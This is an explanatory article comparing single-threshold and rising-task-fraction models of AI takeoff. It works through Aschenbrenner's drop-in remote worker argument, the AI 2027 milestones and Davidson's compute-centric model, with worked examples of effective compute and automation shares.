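# Single thresholds and rising task fractions in models of AI takeoff

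## Two ways to model AI replacing human work

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a modest share of human work to matching and then exceeding people at nearly all of it. Most forecasters model this shift in one of two ways. A threshold model estimates when AI will reach one milestone and assumes that large effects follow from reaching it. A common choice is the drop-in remote worker, an AI that could do a remote employee's job with the same accounts and tools, without anyone redesigning the job. In a task-fraction model, the share of tasks that AI can do rises continuously from near zero to one as computing power and algorithms improve, with no built-in milestone.

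### How fast, and how fast at what

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in *Superintelligence* (2014). As AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, summarises the scheme, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured an earlier period because he thought there was more disagreement about it. His takeoff runs from AI that falls well short of people overall but already has huge economic value to human-level AI. Two people who both forecast a three-year takeoff may therefore mean different periods.

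Speed matters largely because it determines how long people have to react. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* explains that a fast takeoff leaves little time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point where acting is too late. It also shortens the period in which safety researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do much harm. The technology has less time to spread, so one company or state is more likely to gain a lead that nobody can counter. A later arrival date partly compensates for this. For a given computation requirement, human-level AI arrives later in a fast takeoff than in a slow one because weaker systems have done less to speed up research.

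All of this concerns what Davidson calls capabilities takeoff, which is how quickly AI's abilities improve. He distinguishes it from impact takeoff, which is how quickly AI changes the economy. Regulation, safety worries or a shortage of physical equipment could keep a very capable AI out of most industries for decades, so that a sudden gain in ability has a gradual economic effect. More advanced systems could also be easier to adopt than their predecessors, in which case the economic effect would arrive faster than the ability did. Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important and capabilities takeoff easier to forecast.

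Davidson's main measure, which concerns capability, is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. The model's median answer was about three years. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to do the necessary engineering and reorganisation, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" is stronger than "perform". If the world had only enough chips to run one copy of an AI that could perform half of all tasks, that AI could not replace the people doing them. Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is arbitrary. At 5%, a single success such as driverless vehicles could be enough to start the count, and by 50% AI might already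 have transformed the economy.

The best-known impact measure comes from *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects a slow takeoff. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% recently, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. Christiano adds that an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one, which led Davidson to restate the idea as a ratio between successive doubling times. If the economy doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and 2 or less slow. The doubling of world output that ended in 1820 took 223 years, the next took 83 and the one after that 33, so the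 ratios across the Industrial Revolution were about 2.5, and every ratio since has been below 2.

Output is a solid measure, but it can mislead about how steady the underlying progress is. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on this problem, points out that a steadily growing AI sector stays invisible in world output until it is nearly as large as everything else. If the AI sector grows tenfold every year while the rest of the economy stays at 100, then when the sector reaches 12.5, total output is 112.5, rising to 225 a year later. By Christiano's test, this takeoff counts as "fast" because output has doubled in one year with no four-year doubling before it, even though the AI sector's growth rate never changed.

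### What a fraction of tasks counts

A task is a piece of work, such as checking an invoice, and an occupation is a set of tasks that one person is paid to do. The percentage of tasks that AI can do depends on how much each task counts. For example, if a small firm has five tasks and AI can do three of them, AI can do 60% of the firm's tasks if each counts equally.

| Task | Hours a week | Pay per hour | Weekly pay | Can the AI do it? |
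|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 50 | $20 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Entering invoices | 20 | $20 | $400 | Yes |
| Scheduling deliveries | 10 | $20 | $200 | Yes |
| Negotiating contracts | 10 | $120 | $1,200 | No |
| Designing products | 10 | $120 | $1,200 | No |

The same AI can do 60% of the firm's tasks when they are counted equally, 80% when they are weighted by hours, and 40% when they are weighted by wages.

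The plain count is the weakest of these measures because it depends on how finely someone divides the work. If "answering customers" is split into refunds, deliveries and complaints, the AI's share rises to five tasks out of seven, or 71%, while its share of hours or wages stays the same. The choice of measure also matters in national statistics. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, classified 37% of US jobs as ones that people can do entirely from home. These are roughly the jobs a drop-in remote worker could do, and they account for 46% of US wages, so weighting by wages raises the share by nine percentage points.

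Davidson weights each task by the share of all 2020 wages that people earned doing it. Fixing the year keeps the weights constant as AI moves workers from one task to another, but it leaves out tasks that did not exist in 2020.

An AI may be able to do most of a firm's work without being able to do any whole job there. Suppose the firm's clerks do only the three tasks that are easiest to automate, and the AI can do all three. If each clerk then also spends one hour a week on something the AI can't do, such as calming an angry customer, the hours-weighted fraction of tasks it can do hardly changes, but it can no longer take over any job in the firm completely. A milestone defined as replacing a worker depends on the hardest part of the job, so the average over tasks can be high for a long time before that milestone is reached.

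What AI could do also differs from what it is doing. In March 2026, *Labor market impacts*, a paper by the AI company Anthropic, compared the two using a government database of tasks in about 800 US occupations. It measured potential use with ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues made in 2023 of whether a language model could make a task at least twice as fast. It measured actual use by looking for each task in the work-related use of Anthropic's model, Claude, giving full weight where Claude did the task automatically and half weight where it assisted a person. In computer and mathematical occupations, potential use was 94% and actual use was 33%. The raters judged authorising drug refills fully feasible, for example, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it. Legal limits, missing software and the need for a human check all plausibly contribute to the gap.

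It is easy to read too much into the 94%, because halving the time a person needs for a task is far short of replacing that person. The ratings also describe the models of early 2023. The 33% is an underestimate because it covers only one company's product. Davidson's "could readily automate" falls between actual use and technical feasibility. No published statistic measures it directly, so for now people who use task-fraction models have to estimate it by judgement.

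### Effective compute

Most models of both kinds put effective compute on the horizontal axis. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Efficiency is measured relative to a base year. If today's methods reach a given ability with a tenth of the FLOP that the base year's methods required, each FLOP today counts as ten.

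Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and methods ten times as efficient as those of the base year, which makes 10^27 effective FLOP. A year later, it uses five times as much computation, and its methods are another ten times as efficient. It now uses 5 × 10^26 physical FLOP with methods 100 times as efficient as the base year's, which makes 5 × 10^28 effective FLOP, fifty times the year before.

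Those growth rates are roughly the current estimates. The *Trends in AI* page from the research institute Epoch AI puts the growth of training computation for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020. The tenfold figure for software is Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), with a wide 80% interval of 2 to 50. Counting in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, is convenient because it turns multiplication into addition. Fiftyfold growth is 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, so effective compute grows by four orders of magnitude in about 2.4 years. With Ho's low figure for software it takes four years, and with the high one about 20 months. These times exclude any speedup from AI helping with research along the way.

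Treating software as one multiplier implies that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a huge one. This simplification probably matters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that replacing the older LSTM with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The paper attributed 88% of the total gain by 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit grows with scale: the move to the Transformer and a better division of computation between model size and training data. Ho notes that this estimate extrapolates to 10^23 FLOP from experiments no larger than 10^18 FLOP, so the exact share is not very reliable. But if the benefit does grow with scale, the two factors in effective compute are not independent, and a slowdown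 in building data centres would also slow measured software progress. Ho also suspects that better training data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress.

### A step and a curve

Write *C* for the effective compute of the largest training run and *f(C)* for the fraction of tasks that AI can do. A pure threshold model is then a step:

$$f(C)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } C<T\\ 1 & \text{if } C\ge T\end{cases}$$

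where *T* is the amount of effective compute that suffices for the milestone. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which Davidson set out to extend, has this structure. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, projected the growth of training runs, and read off the date at which the second line crosses the first. Cotra did not know *T* and used a probability distribution over it, so the resulting forecast is a smooth curve of rising probability. That smoothness is easy to mistake for gradual automation. It expresses doubt about where the step is, and for any particular value of *T* the model still has one.

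A task-fraction model replaces the step with a climb between two points. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, has an especially simple version. Below a starting level of effective compute, the fraction stays at its initial value *f₀*. From there to *T* it rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

$$f(C)=f_0+(1-f_0)\,\frac{\log_{10}C-(\log_{10}T-\Delta)}{\Delta}$$

Above *T* the fraction stays at 1. The compute gap Δ is the number of orders of magnitude of compute between AI that begins to automate a noticeable share of tasks and AI that can do all of them. As an illustration, let *f₀* be 10%, *T* be 10^32 and Δ be 4. The fraction starts to rise at 10^28, and each factor of ten adds 22.5 percentage points, so AI can do 55% of tasks at 10^30 and 77.5% at 10^31. If Δ is 1 instead, the fraction stays at 10% until 10^31, and the next factor of ten adds all 90 points.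 If compute grows by 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, crossing the gap takes 2.4 years when Δ is 4 and about seven months when Δ is 1.

As Δ approaches zero, the curve becomes a step, so the two kinds of model are less different than they seem. A smooth curve also does not guarantee a slow takeoff.

A task-fraction model can also include milestones. A forecaster can mark a point on the curve, such as the level of compute at which AI can do the hardest task in some remote job, and give it a name and a date. The AI Futures Model does something similar with several named levels of ability. A threshold model still differs in how it treats AI that hasn't reached the milestone. In a task-fraction model, AI that does 30% or 60% of tasks earns money, attracts investment and speeds up research, and these effects change the milestone's date. A threshold model leaves them out or treats them as small.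 Christiano expects them to be large because he thinks somebody will build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI first, and that this version would transform the world almost as much. Anyone defending a single threshold has to deny one of those claims or argue that the world will pass through the middle of the curve too quickly for it to matter.

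## The case for a single threshold: an AI that can replace a remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made the best-known argument that the world could pass through the middle of the curve too quickly for that stretch to matter much. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening essay of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he laid out a path from the chatbots of the time to a drop-in remote worker by the end of 2027.

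His confidence varies within the essay. Early on he calls it "strikingly plausible" that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Near the end he writes that "we are on course" for AI that can automate basically every job people can do remotely, but adds that the error bars are large. Companies might run out of training data, or AI might remain an expert chatbot and never become a coworker.

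### The 2024 forecast

Aschenbrenner estimates that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, and therefore another jump in ability of roughly the same size. That best guess looks a little high, because he expects computation and algorithms to each add half an order of magnitude a year, which makes four in four years. Reaching five would take something like a $100 billion computing cluster, which he calls only plausible.

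Increasing effective compute makes a chatbot smarter, but Aschenbrenner thinks turning it into a worker also requires "unhobbling", which means removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. He compares GPT-4 to a bright new hire five minutes into the job who knows nothing about the company, so he wants AI that can read the firm's documents and message history as a new employee would. People disagree about whether reading is enough or AI also needs continual learning. GPT-4 could also reason usefully for only a few hundred tokens (word fragments), which he equates to a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would correspond to months. Finally, AI would have to use a computer the way people do, including video calls and ordinary office software. He thinks the underlying model might not need to be much better than GPT-4 once developers have fixed these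 limits.

He doesn't claim to know how much effective compute the threshold requires. He expects AI to cross it soon because he thinks this uncertainty should be spread over orders of magnitude of compute rather than over years, and by his count the world will pass through more than ten orders of magnitude this decade. That growth comes from companies multiplying their spending and switching to specialised chips. Neither can continue for long, so growth should slow sharply in the early 2030s. If AI hasn't crossed the threshold by then, the crossing could be a long way off.

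### Why replacing a worker could matter more than helping one

A bookkeeper and a customer-service agent know different things, but both have to learn a firm's procedures, keep track of unfinished work for days and use several programs at once. An AI that can't do these things falls short in both jobs. Once it can, it may become employable in these and many other jobs at about the same time. This is the main reason to expect a single threshold for office work rather than one for each occupation.

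A replacement also spares the firm from redesigning the job. An AI that does half of a job creates tedious work, which Aschenbrenner calls "schlep", because the firm has to divide the job into parts, build software to connect them and retrain the staff. He thinks a drop-in worker would be much easier to integrate because it uses the firm's existing arrangements for people. He therefore expects a "sonic boom", in which the better AI arrives before firms have finished adapting to the weaker one, though he only calls it "plausible" that the schlep will take longer than the unhobbling. If it does, he writes, the jump in economic value "could be somewhat discontinuous".

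Suppose an insurer needs three years to rebuild its claims department around an AI that can do half the work, and that this AI becomes available in 2026. If a drop-in replacement for the workers arrives in 2028 and takes a month to onboard, the insurer abandons the unfinished rebuild and goes from almost no automation to nearly full automation within weeks. If the replacement arrives in 2032, half the work has already been automated for three years, so the jump is only about half as large. The size of the jump therefore depends on whether the insurer can finish adopting the weaker AI before the stronger one is invented. Managers who expect a replacement in 2028 also have a reason not to start rebuilding in 2026.

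Copying makes the effect bigger. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the next essay in the series, Aschenbrenner points out that a company would only have to train and onboard one automated researcher, which it could then copy. He estimates that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. No human profession can grow like that, because each new member takes as long to train as the last. *The Leopold Model*, a critique that questions the trend lines, still calls Aschenbrenner's timeline after the first drop-in workers "strangely slow".

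The remaining reason for using a threshold is that it makes forecasts easier to check. A prediction that AI will be able to do a software engineer's job by March 2027 will be either true or false when the date comes, whereas it is hard to disprove that AI will do "a growing share of tasks". Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason for being so specific in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI development. A scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports.

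It can still be hard to tell whether a milestone has been reached. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January 2026 prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, AI was proving dozens of theorems and the prediction seemed clearly wrong, but on inspection the author found the result more ambiguous.

### What counts as replacing a worker

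Forecasters who expect "human-level AI" in the same year may mean quite different things by it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" by a list of properties in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. The *AI 2027* forecasters began with a numerical specification for a "superhuman coder" and later adopted a question about what an employer would give up. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a version of that question to define the Automated Coder (AC).

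| Milestone | Test | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-in remote worker | Joins a firm like a new hire, uses its software and finishes projects that take a person weeks | Which jobs, how good a worker, and at what cost |
| Powerful AI | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields; better than the most capable people at anything done through a computer; works alone for weeks; runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Which fields count, and who judges |
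| Superhuman coder | With 5% of its computing power, a company can run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human researchers, each 30 times as fast as its best coder | Outsiders can't see the measurements |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | No company actually has to choose |

Amodei's standard is much higher than Aschenbrenner's. An AI could be good enough to replace an average accountant and still fall far short of what Amodei calls powerful AI. Because his definition has many parts, AI can meet some of them years before others. One of his examples is proving unsolved theorems, which AI already does.

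The employer test has the advantage of combining quality, speed, cost and reliability in a single decision. It is also easier to pass than it sounds, because it compares AI working without people to people working without AI. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain is improving its algorithms ten times as fast by June 2027 as people could alone. Removing its human researchers would halve that speed, but AI alone would still be five times as fast as people alone, so OpenBrain would rather keep the AI than the researchers.

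### *AI 2027* as a chain of thresholds

In *AI 2027* the drop-in worker is a by-product. OpenBrain first uses AI to automate its own research and has a superhuman coder for four months before it sells a remote worker. In July 2027, in a chapter called "The Cheap Remote Worker", it releases a cheaper version of its AI that is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Aschenbrenner's second essay similarly argues that AI doesn't have to automate everything, because automating AI research is enough to start the feedback that leads to the rest.

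Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) use four milestones in the companion *Takeoff Forecast*. They estimated how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next with a fixed supply of computing power and no help from AI. They then assumed a speed-up, or uplift, for algorithmic research at each milestone.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Uplift | Years for people alone to reach the next milestone (median) |
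|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5x | 4, with a 15% chance of zero |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the best researcher's job, but faster and in many copies | August 2027 | 25x | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best researcher | November 2027 | 250x | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000x | |

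The uplift rises gradually between milestones. If it grows exponentially with the amount of research completed, then the calendar time *t* for a gap is approximately

$$t=\frac{H}{m_1}\cdot\frac{1-m_1/m_2}{\ln(m_2/m_1)}$$

where *H* is the time people alone would need and *m₁* and *m₂* are the uplifts at the start and end. For the gap of 19 years, with uplift rising from 25 to 250, this gives 0.30 years, or less than four months. For the gap of 95 years it gives 0.16 years, or about two months. Both match the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation.

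The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are very uncertain. The 80% interval for the 19-year gap runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and the one for the 95-year gap runs from 2.4 to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated the 25x uplift by multiplying separate improvements together, but they rejected the result, 417x, as too high. Their second estimate starts with researchers working 30 times as fast, who would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought, which reduces the gain to about 7x. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland then reduce the total to 26x because the researchers would be copies of one another.

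A third method, based on a survey of five people who had worked at leading AI companies, gave 24x. Both estimates include the same factor of 2.5, which came from asking eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

The scenario was also faster than most of its authors expected. In *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. The group's later model, announced in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it assumed less uplift before that point.

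### Where the argument needs a jump in ability

The sonic boom requires only a jump in adoption. AI's abilities could improve steadily while firms hold off, until a model can replace a remote worker and many firms buy it at once. In Davidson's terms, this would be a fast impact takeoff with a gradual capabilities takeoff. The jump could also fail to happen for reasons unrelated to ability. A drop-in worker still needs access to confidential accounts, somebody has to be liable for its mistakes, and Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation could slow its use in medicine and law.

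Copying an AI can raise output suddenly without a jump in ability, but only if the AI can do the whole job. If it does 90% of a researcher's work, a company can run a million copies and people will still have to do the other 10%. Aschenbrenner concedes that this remainder would become the bottleneck, which makes his own forecast partly a task-fraction model. He guesses that the bottleneck would cause a delay of a couple of years, with early versions of an automated researcher in 2026 or 2027 and a tenfold acceleration by 2028.

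A single threshold for all remote jobs is more demanding, because it requires AI to become good enough at many kinds of work within a short time. So far, AI has advanced much further in coding than in other remote work. Amodei reported in January 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. Seven months later, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) still listed the broad automation of office work outside coding as a threshold that might lie ahead. This gap counts against the idea that a few shared limitations were holding AI back equally in every kind of work.

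*AI 2027* assumes only a small increase in uplift at its first threshold, the superhuman coder. OpenBrain's uplift is 1.5x in early 2026 and 3x in January 2027, and the superhuman coder raises it to 4x in March. The increase is small because experiments still take time and people still have to choose which ones to run. Uplift then rises to 10x in June, 25x in August and about 50x in September. A steady relationship between research effort and ability is enough to produce this pattern if each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to outweigh diminishing returns.

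### The forecast in late 2026

Aschenbrenner's deadline is still a year away, and the trends he relied on have held up. Epoch AI estimates that effective compute is growing by 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 1.0 in his trend lines. Using the low end of Epoch AI's range for software progress, total growth is still about 1.0. AI that reasons at length before answering, which he treated as an unsolved problem, is now standard. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

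The prediction of a sonic boom has held up less well, because AI that falls short of a drop-in worker already earns a lot of money. According to You and Bye, the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later and $105 billion by August 2026. The total is slightly inflated, since Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its share. *AI 2027*, written in April 2025, projected $35 billion of revenue for OpenBrain in the whole of 2026. Anthropic's annual rate alone had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

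But revenue growth has not been smooth. OpenAI made $28 million in 2022, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its revenue to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023. Growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. You and Bye suggest that the acceleration in 2026 may have a similar cause, since coding agents became good enough to rely on in late 2025. These jumps look like threshold effects, but there have been at least two, both well below the level of a drop-in worker. You and Bye estimate that the generative AI market is still only about a thousandth the size of the world economy, so a much larger jump remains possible if AI becomes equally dependable at other office work.

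## A rising fraction of tasks: Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built his 2023 model to work out by how much AI that can do only some tasks speeds up the automation of the rest. It treats takeoff as a distance and a speed. The distance is the compute gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. The speed is how fast the effective compute used in the largest training run grows. Most of the model's complexity goes into calculating the speed, which rises as AI takes over more of the research.

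### The two ends of the gap

The upper end is the effective compute needed to train AGI (artificial general intelligence), which Davidson defines as AI, possibly many systems working together, that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks. He started from Cotra's biological anchors report, which estimated training requirements by comparison with biological quantities such as the computation a human brain performs. Cotra's median for transformative AI was 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Davidson multiplied this by ten, to 10^36, because he thinks AGI is harder. That is more than eleven orders of magnitude above the largest training run he knew of in mid-2022, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

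Davidson's model assumes that some amount of computation, even if absurdly large, would have been enough to build AGI with the ideas of 2020. In the model, better algorithms reduce the amount needed, and nobody has to discover a new kind of AI.

For the lower end, Davidson's best guess is 10^32. AI at that level could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by 2020 wages. It would be worth about $10 trillion a year, since roughly half of the world's $100 trillion output goes to labour. The model also needs a compute requirement for every other percentage, and the *Takeoff speeds report* calls its method of filling these in "pretty hacky".

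### Why four orders of magnitude

The AI of 2022 sets a loose upper limit on the gap. Davidson thought that even a training run of 10^27 effective FLOP, about 300 times the largest of the time, would produce AI that could perform fewer than 20% of tasks. The gap between the 20% level and 10^36 is therefore at most nine orders of magnitude. Within this limit, he considered several kinds of evidence and gave each a weight from 1 to 5.

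| Evidence | Gap it suggests, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| How much the compute requirement differs between kinds of task | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| How quickly AI improves at one kind of task | About 5 | 3 |
| Training on long tasks rather than short ones | More than 5 | 2 |
| Brain size and ability across animal species | About 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
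| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The first row draws on Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of how successive GPT models would score on a set of language tests. In it, scores on the easiest test pass 90% with about four orders of magnitude less compute than scores on the hardest. Davidson cut this gap to three because newer training methods get more from each increase in compute, then added two because paid work is much more varied than language tests.

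The argument from human brains points the other way. Davidson estimated from studies of brain volume that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is 24 such steps, or about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. Since a model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much computation to train, the gap would be two orders of magnitude. The argument's weakness is that AI doesn't have a human mix of strengths. A calculator, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. Such uneven strengths widen the gap by letting fairly weak AI do some tasks early, so Davidson raised the estimate a little.

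His reason for a narrower gap is that firms may struggle to use AI that can do only part of a job. For example, an economy might have 100 small tasks, with each job made up of 90 of them, and firms might be unable to use AI in a job until the AI can do 80 of those 90. If AI masters the tasks one at a time in random order, firms get almost no use from it while it masters most of them. Then nearly every job becomes partly automatable at about the same time, and fully automatable soon after.

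Davidson settled on a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible. His estimate depends on how much compute AGI needs. He would guess two to three orders of magnitude if it needs only 10^30 FLOP, and five to six if it needs 10^38 or more.

### Crossing the gap with human effort alone

Effective compute in the largest training run is the money spent on it, times the computation each dollar buys, times the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson expected all three to grow faster once governments and large companies "wake up" to what AI could be worth, which he guessed happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. He split spending into the world's total supply of AI chips and the share used in one training run.

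| Input | Growth after the wake-up | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's chips in the largest run | About threefold a year, up to a cap of around 10% | Past growth, slowed for engineering problems |
| World spending on chips | Doubles every 3 years | Chipmakers' revenue, time to build a factory, wartime munitions output |
| Computation per dollar | Doubles every 3 years, then gradually faster | About five doublings for each doubling of all research spending to date |
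| Efficiency of algorithms | Doubles every 2.2 years | About 1.25 doublings for each doubling of all research spending to date |

The report describes these numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". In a simple estimate based on them, raising the share of chips covers one order of magnitude in about two years and then stops, because there are no more chips to divert. The other three inputs add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so they need roughly eight years to cover the remaining three orders of magnitude. If the gap were only two orders of magnitude, the same calculation would give two or three years.

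### What partial automation adds

The full model repeats a cycle. It calculates the size of the largest training run and uses that to determine which tasks AI can now do. It then checks whether there are enough chips to replace the people doing those tasks, and calculates how much research and the economy speed up as a result.

Suppose AI automates half of all tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half, which doubles the labour, and so the output, on each remaining task. If AI keeps pace with that doubled output on its own half, total output doubles. AI can also go further, because a company can run many more copies than there were workers, but the gain is limited because the human half becomes a bottleneck. For an automated share *x*, Davidson's best guess at the strength of that bottleneck puts the gain in this range:

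$$\frac{1}{1-x}\;\le\;\text{gain}\;\le\;\frac{1}{(1-x)^{3}}$$

Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating 50% by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64. Automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the first. The same formula applies to research, with "output" meaning research done per year.

The full model adds another limit, because some work needs equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson guessed that unlimited AGI with no extra equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up chip research about 100-fold. In software research, the equipment is the computing power used for experiments.

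Faster research then feeds back into the next training run. A better algorithm increases that run's effective compute, so AI can do more tasks. It also lets the same chips run more copies of the AI already doing research. Better chips have both effects too, but more slowly, because factories have to make them first. The remaining feedback comes from economic growth. If AI raises growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster.

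These loops are weak at first. In a simplified version of the model, AI has to automate about a quarter of research tasks before it adds more to the growth of research effort than extra people and money do. That point comes somewhat later when bottlenecks are included. Davidson assumed that AI research is easier to automate than the average job. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it may do 40% of those in AI research.

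### Three years, give or take a lot

Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. Its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can change the inputs. With Davidson's best guesses but no automation, the full model gives about 12 years from 20% to 100% of tasks, longer than the simple estimate because it includes more delays. Including automation shortens this to about five years.

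The headline figure of three years is the median of 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from Davidson's ranges. It is lower than five years partly because the simulations exclude combinations of inputs that imply AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks or 5% of research tasks. Excluding them removes many of the widest gaps and lowers the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The rest of the difference comes from cases where AI research is much easier to automate than other work.

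The simulations' 80% interval runs from 0.8 to 12.5 years. After adjusting for things the model leaves out, Davidson gave his own interval as 0.3 to 20 years, again with a median of three.

Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI. Suppose 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so that a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If the work is 100 times as hard by the time AGI arrives, a doubling takes 4 million researcher-years. But a company that can train an AGI with 10^32 effective FLOP in four months could use a tenth of the same chips to run about 100 million copies. Those copies would do 4 million researcher-years of work in about two weeks. Davidson's own estimate for the first doubling is more cautious, at one month.

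Whether each later doubling comes faster than the last depends on how quickly research gets harder. If each doubling of total research effort more than doubles efficiency, progress accelerates even on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson's central value is 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, which is enough for acceleration, but his range of 0.8 to 5 includes values that are too low. Slow experiments or training runs that take months could also hold progress back, though he thought a year would be enough.

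### How a continuous takeoff can be fast

Each increase in effective compute adds a few more tasks to those AI can perform, so the model has no sudden jumps. Takeoff can still be over within a year, because continuity doesn't limit how steep the rise is. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height, yet nobody would want to ski down it.

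In Davidson's fastest cases, most of the steepness comes from increased spending. If the gap is two orders of magnitude or less and the largest training run uses a small share of the world's chips, one company could cross the gap by buying most of a leading chipmaker's output for a year and training a model 100 times as large as any before, without any scientific advance or help from AI. Scaling up early makes this scenario less likely because it leaves fewer chips to divert later. Davidson doesn't recommend early scaling, however, because it might also bring the wake-up forward and leave less time to prepare.

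Takeoff also tends to be faster if AGI is easy to build, because a low training requirement leaves less room for a wide gap and AI reaches 20% of tasks while there are still plenty of chips to divert. When Davidson reran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

### What happened to the dates

Davidson's dates are now mainly of historical interest. The median simulation reached full automation of cognitive tasks in 2043, and the best-guess scenario reached it in 2044. The best-guess date moved about five years earlier if AI could make up for a smaller training run by using more computation at runtime. The AI Futures Project gives the model's original forecast as 2040. It reported in December 2025 that compute and algorithms had both improved faster than Davidson expected, and that updating the model moves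 the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, traces most of the error to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. It draws on a 2025 re-estimate by John Crox, who replaced the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements and got AGI in 2030. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured figure was 3. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

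The low figure comes from a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because nobody could practise on it directly, and Davidson adopted a doubling time of two and a half years. He called this conservative and noted that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems than on easy ones like that image test.

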